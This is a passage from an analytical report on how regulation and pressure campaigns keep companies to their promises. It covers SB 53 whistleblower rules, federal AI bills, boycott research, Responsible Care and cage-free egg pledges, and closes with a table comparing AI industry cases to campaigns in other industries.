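SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a breach of the law or a substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously, and must give them monthly updates on the company's response.

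If an employee sues and shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce "clear and convincing" evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But this part of the law doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist, and legislators removed contractors, whom an earlier draft had covered. It is not clear whether these protections would help the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026, since that depends on their jobs, what they disclosed and to whom.

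The law indirectly protects other employees, such as engineers outside the safety team. California already protected workers who report illegal conduct to the authorities, but this did not cover reports of a broken safety framework, because breaking one was not illegal. Now that it is, the older law covers those reports too.

### Federal bills in December 2026

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

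The FRONTIER Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Rubio-Licht reported that OpenAI backed the plan in September, when it would have required developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

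Under any of these bills, the regulator could still block a company's model even if the company had weakened its own framework. The regulator would need enough expertise to judge the model and enough independence to act when the White House wanted companies to move faster.

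## What makes pressure last: evidence from many campaigns

Baron (2003) pointed out that people mostly remember the boycotts that worked, and thought a full record of attempts would probably show that most fail. Nike and Russell Athletic are famous cases partly because both companies gave in. Studies of many campaigns give a better idea of how often pressure succeeds, and some also show what happened after public attention faded.

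### How often boycotted companies give in

King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, collected 133 boycotts of companies, with 189 targets, that five national American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Religious grievances were the most common cause, at 23 percent, while labour issues accounted for 10 percent. King cites estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think* reports that 53 of the 144 firms in an earlier sample, or 37 percent, gave in.

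These rates still overstate how often boycotts succeed, because the sample included only boycotts that a major newspaper covered. They also count concessions that were easy for companies to make. In 2001 Toyota withdrew an advertisement that Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition said reinforced racial stereotypes, and announced plans to raise its spending with minority businesses by 35 percent. Anyone could confirm that the advertisement was gone, but checking whether Toyota followed through on the spending required continued monitoring.

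Lost sales do not seem to explain why companies concede. "The typical boycott doesn't have much impact on sales revenue," King said in Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*. Shoppers tend to buy out of habit, and many people who join a boycott were never customers. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had already been falling. An earlier fall in sales made no significant difference. Journalists may give more coverage to boycotts that already look likely to win, so the coverage may not have caused all of these concessions.

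The factory campaigns may have hurt sales more than most campaigns do. In *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?*, Soule (2021) reports that sales fell 4.7 percent after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s, and that Fruit of the Loom lost $50 million in sales during the 2009 dispute over its Honduran factory, when universities were cutting ties with its Russell brand.

King also compared each target's share price with its expected level on the day activists announced the boycott and the day after, and found an average fall of 0.43 percent. Results varied so much between companies that, by a rough calculation from King's figures, this average fall could be due to chance. Later coverage may have done more damage. Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports an average fall of 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage.

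But most boycotts got very little coverage after the first reports. Over the next six months, the average target appeared in only 0.59 more articles across all five newspapers, and no target appeared in more than six. (King stopped counting if the company conceded.) Large, formal organisations attracted more coverage than informal groups. The most admired companies attracted several times as much coverage as companies with weaker reputations, which is why King advises them to concede early. By 2017, however, King thought there were so many boycotts that a target might do better to "wait it out".

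Pressure may last longer when it influences investors. King found in other work that shareholder activism affects a company's long-term financial performance more than boycotts do, because analysts assume that shareholders have inside knowledge (Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?*). In a related study summarised by the Scholars Strategy Network, companies that environmental activists often challenged received worse environmental risk ratings, which hurt their finances. A poor rating can keep harming a company after newspapers have stopped covering the story.

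### Do shoppers pay for better conditions?

Shoppers can also reward a company for treating workers well. Most people say in surveys that they would pay extra for this, but their answers are weak evidence of what they do in a shop, so Hiscox, a political scientist at Harvard, ran an experiment in a large New York store. Sales of some brands rose by about 10 percent when the store labelled them as made under fair labour standards. When it also raised their prices by 10 to 20 percent, sales rose by 16 to 33 percent, perhaps because the higher price made the label more believable.

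Later experiments found that the effect depended on the product. Hainmueller and Hiscox worked with Gap to test labels about fair labour standards in 111 Banana Republic outlet stores, where most customers were looking for low prices. The labels raised sales of a more expensive women's item by 14 percent but had no detectable effect on cheaper items. In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira found that a Fair Trade label raised sales of a grocery chain's two most popular coffees by almost 10 percent, compared with a meaningless label. Sales of the more expensive coffee held steady when its price rose by 8 percent, but a 9 percent rise in the price of the cheaper one cut its sales by 30 percent.

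A 10 percent increase in sales could pay for a large rise in factory wages. Suppose a shoe company keeps 40 cents of every dollar of sales after paying its suppliers. If a label raises sales from $100 to $110, the company has an extra $4 to spend on its factories, about 3.6 percent of its new revenue. Factory labour made up about 4 percent of the cost of a Nike shoe in the late 1990s, so a company with similar costs could raise factory wages by around 90 percent without losing money.

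That calculation is optimistic for an industry as a whole. The labelled brands in New York gained market share, so some of their extra sales came from rivals, and much of the gain would disappear if every brand carried the label. The shoppers also had the information in front of them when they chose, whereas boycotters often have to remember a newspaper story from six months earlier.

### Activism with and without an active regulator

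Companies may also improve their conduct because they expect a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by the economists Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad, models how this expectation affects activists. Egorov (2018) explains the model for general readers. In it, a company can reform voluntarily, activists can boycott it, and a regulator can force it to change. Each chooses when to act, knowing that the others may act first.

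An example with invented numbers illustrates the main result. A company's factory causes harm that the company could stop at a cost of 60. If the government forced it to stop the harm, the company would pay 100, because official rules are less flexible, and the government would spend 20 on administration. A boycott costs the company 10 a month and takes up the activists' time and money.

If the government will never act, the company has no reason to reform until activists threaten a boycott. Once it expects a boycott to last more than six months, reforming is cheaper than enduring it. The activists then get what they wanted, and the company is worse off than if boycotts were impossible.

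Now suppose the government is willing to act. If regulation were the only remedy, officials would impose it immediately. But the company might reform voluntarily and save them the 20, so they wait. A year later, just before they lose patience, the company reforms. It has paid 60 late instead of 100 at once, and the harm has continued for 12 months. The activists would have done better if the company had been unable to reform voluntarily.

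Egorov and Harstad therefore conclude that boycotts and self-regulation help activists and hurt companies when no regulator is active, but do the opposite when one is. Egorov notes that calls to boycott airlines rarely take off, even after shocking stories such as a passenger being dragged from a flight. That would fit the model, since governments regulate airlines closely.

The AI commitments of 2023 may be an example of delay. They were meant to last until regulation replaced them, and Congress has still not passed any of the main bills on the most advanced AI. But Congress might have been just as slow without the commitments. Voluntary safety frameworks may also have made the laws in California, New York and the EU easier to write. The model also doesn't fit Indonesia well, because campaigners there helped to enforce a law that already existed.

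### A chemical industry scheme without sanctions

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company suffered for its rivals' accidents. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

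The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. Each member chose its own goals, assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

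King and Lenox tested whether this worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. (Andrew King is a different researcher from Brayden King.) They used the emissions that 3,606 American chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and compared each plant with others in its line of business, allowing for size. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers. King and Lenox found no evidence that members then improved faster than non-members, and their simplest comparison suggested that members improved more slowly.

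The slower improvement was not statistically significant after controlling for lasting differences between companies. That test has little statistical power, because it relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up members' pollution cuts, but weak evidence that it slowed them.

Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half over the period, so a member could have published impressive progress every year without doing any better than a company outside the scheme. Non-members started to improve faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and officials may have turned their attention to companies that had not joined. If so, joining protected a company from the pressure that had led the industry to create the scheme.

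*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later study of 3,278 plants, again found that members did worse on pollution than comparable non-members. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that members had fewer accidents. A company has its own reasons to prevent an explosion, which destroys its equipment and makes the news, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people.

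American nuclear power companies set up a similar scheme with better results. King and Lenox cite research crediting the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members, and they competed less with each other. It could also turn to the government's nuclear regulator. It twice gave the regulator its private assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Responsible Care eventually added outside checks too, and made independent certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

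### Cage-free eggs and the AI campaigners who copied them

Animal welfare groups have persuaded hundreds of food companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens by a stated date. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of these groups, publishes a yearly count of the companies that have kept their promises. According to its August 2025 report, companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the pledges due by the end of 2024, up from 89 percent a year earlier (Sarfas, in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). The count covered 1,147 companies, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*.

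That is a remarkable record for promises that mostly began as voluntary ones, but the figure counts a small restaurant chain the same as a giant supermarket, so the share of promised eggs that are cage-free could be higher or lower. It also leaves out pledges due after 2024. In the United States, 45.7 percent of laying hens were cage-free at the time of the report. Staff at The Humane League, which belongs to the coalition, estimated in *Cage-free in the US* that at most 2 to 3 percent of Asia's eggs were cage-free, although about 60 percent of the world's caged hens live there.

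Companies can also find new ways to keep the promise. Open Wing Alliance (2026) announced that Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops in airports and stations, had reached 100 percent cage-free eggs worldwide. In Asia, 62 percent of its supply was physically cage-free, and the company also used egg credits, which pay for cage-free production elsewhere. It disclosed the split, so campaigners could decide whether credits were good enough.

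Laws as well as campaigns moved companies away from eggs from caged hens. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* notes that a rise in pledges during a campaign does not prove the campaign caused it. The EU banned the most restrictive cages from 2012, and ten American states have banned cages for laying hens or restricted the sale of eggs from caged ones. A supermarket in one of those states gives up little by promising to sell cage-free eggs if the law already requires them.

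AI campaigners have borrowed directly from this movement. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, who used to work in animal advocacy, explained that animal groups first got local restaurants to drop foie gras and worked up to getting McDonald's to phase out eggs from caged hens. The Midas Project similarly started with Cognition, a start-up that makes AI coding agents, because it was "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this". The group's later grades for the Seoul commitments resemble the yearly cage-free count.

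This approach is harder to use on AI. Animal groups could win over hundreds of companies before confronting the most stubborn ones, and each new pledge encouraged farmers to produce more cage-free eggs. Only about a dozen companies matter for the most dangerous AI models, so campaigners soon have to confront the largest. A promise of "adequate safeguards" is also vaguer than "cage-free by 2024", which describes a physical fact about a supply chain, because each AI company can define "adequate" in its own framework.

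*Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* warns that a campaign can lead companies to "do more to look better, rather than doing more to be better". One of its examples is an advertising campaign that attacked AI companies over their responsible scaling policies. Some evidence from other industries supports this worry. The Scholars Strategy Network summary reports that companies make more public claims about their good works after a boycott, especially if they have a good reputation to protect.

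### Five conditions for lasting pressure

These studies and the individual cases suggest that pressure lasts when outsiders can check whether the promise is being kept and somebody keeps checking after news coverage fades. It also helps if the company depends on buyers or staff who can act together, if its rivals bear the same costs, and if a court or regulator could step in. The table gives ratings for nine cases on these conditions. The ratings are rough judgements, and nine cases are too few to show which condition matters most.

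| Case | Checkable promise | Permanent monitor | Concentrated buyer or workforce | Cost shared by rivals | Legal threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian shoe factories | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Higher wages by 1996, later record unclear |
| Russell Athletic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by contract | New plant and 1,200 workers rehired |
| Bangladesh Accord | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, by contract | Brands still signing after 13 years |
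| Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety | Yes | For five years | Yes | Mostly | Partly | 93% of required repairs |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No faster cuts in pollution |
| Cage-free eggs | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | In some places | 92% of pledges due by 2024 kept |
| Google's weapons ban | Partly | No | In 2018 | No | No | Dropped after almost seven years |
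| Anthropic's pause pledge | Partly | No | No | No | No | Dropped after 29 months |
| OpenAI's Pentagon contract | Partly | No | No | No | No | Amended within days |

Google's promise not to build weapons was vague but lasted, perhaps because it ruled out little that the company wanted to do. A clear promise isn't enough by itself, since Mistral and Zhipu missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework.

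Nike's permanent monitors did not bring improvement at most of the factories researchers could follow, but Nike employed these monitors, and its own prices and deadlines were part of the problem. The cage-free count comes from groups that can start a new campaign against any company that falls behind. A permanent monitor therefore seems to need independence from the company and allies who will act on its findings.

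OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract even though its critics included scattered consumers and it probably lost less than 1 percent of its American app users to the boycott. Brayden King's research helps explain this, since bad publicity can worry a company that has lost few sales. In an earlier study of protests, King and Sarah Soule found that the number of protesters did not affect how far a company's share price fell (BYU News' *Stock prices drop when protests make headlines*). But OpenAI gave up little by changing the wording. Reopening a factory costs much more, and Russell did that only when universities threatened to withhold their licences.

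Some companies have kept expensive promises that their rivals had not made. Alta Gracia paid a living wage for 11 years, and Anthropic lost its Pentagon business by refusing new terms. The convictions of owners or managers may be enough to make a company keep such a promise, but campaigners can't rely on them. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge the same week it refused the Pentagon, partly because it did not expect competitors to pause.

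The Alliance's suppliers completed most of their repairs even though no union could sue the brands. However, the brands had committed for only five years, and it was the factories that risked losing orders. Responsible Care is harder to explain, because its members did no better than other chemical companies even though the industry had good reason to fear new laws. Those laws would have applied to the whole industry, so a company that did nothing kept all the savings and bore only a small part of the risk. The nuclear regulator, by contrast, could shut down an individual plant. California's attorney general can also act against one AI company at a time, but the small fines under SB 53 are a much weaker threat than a shutdown.
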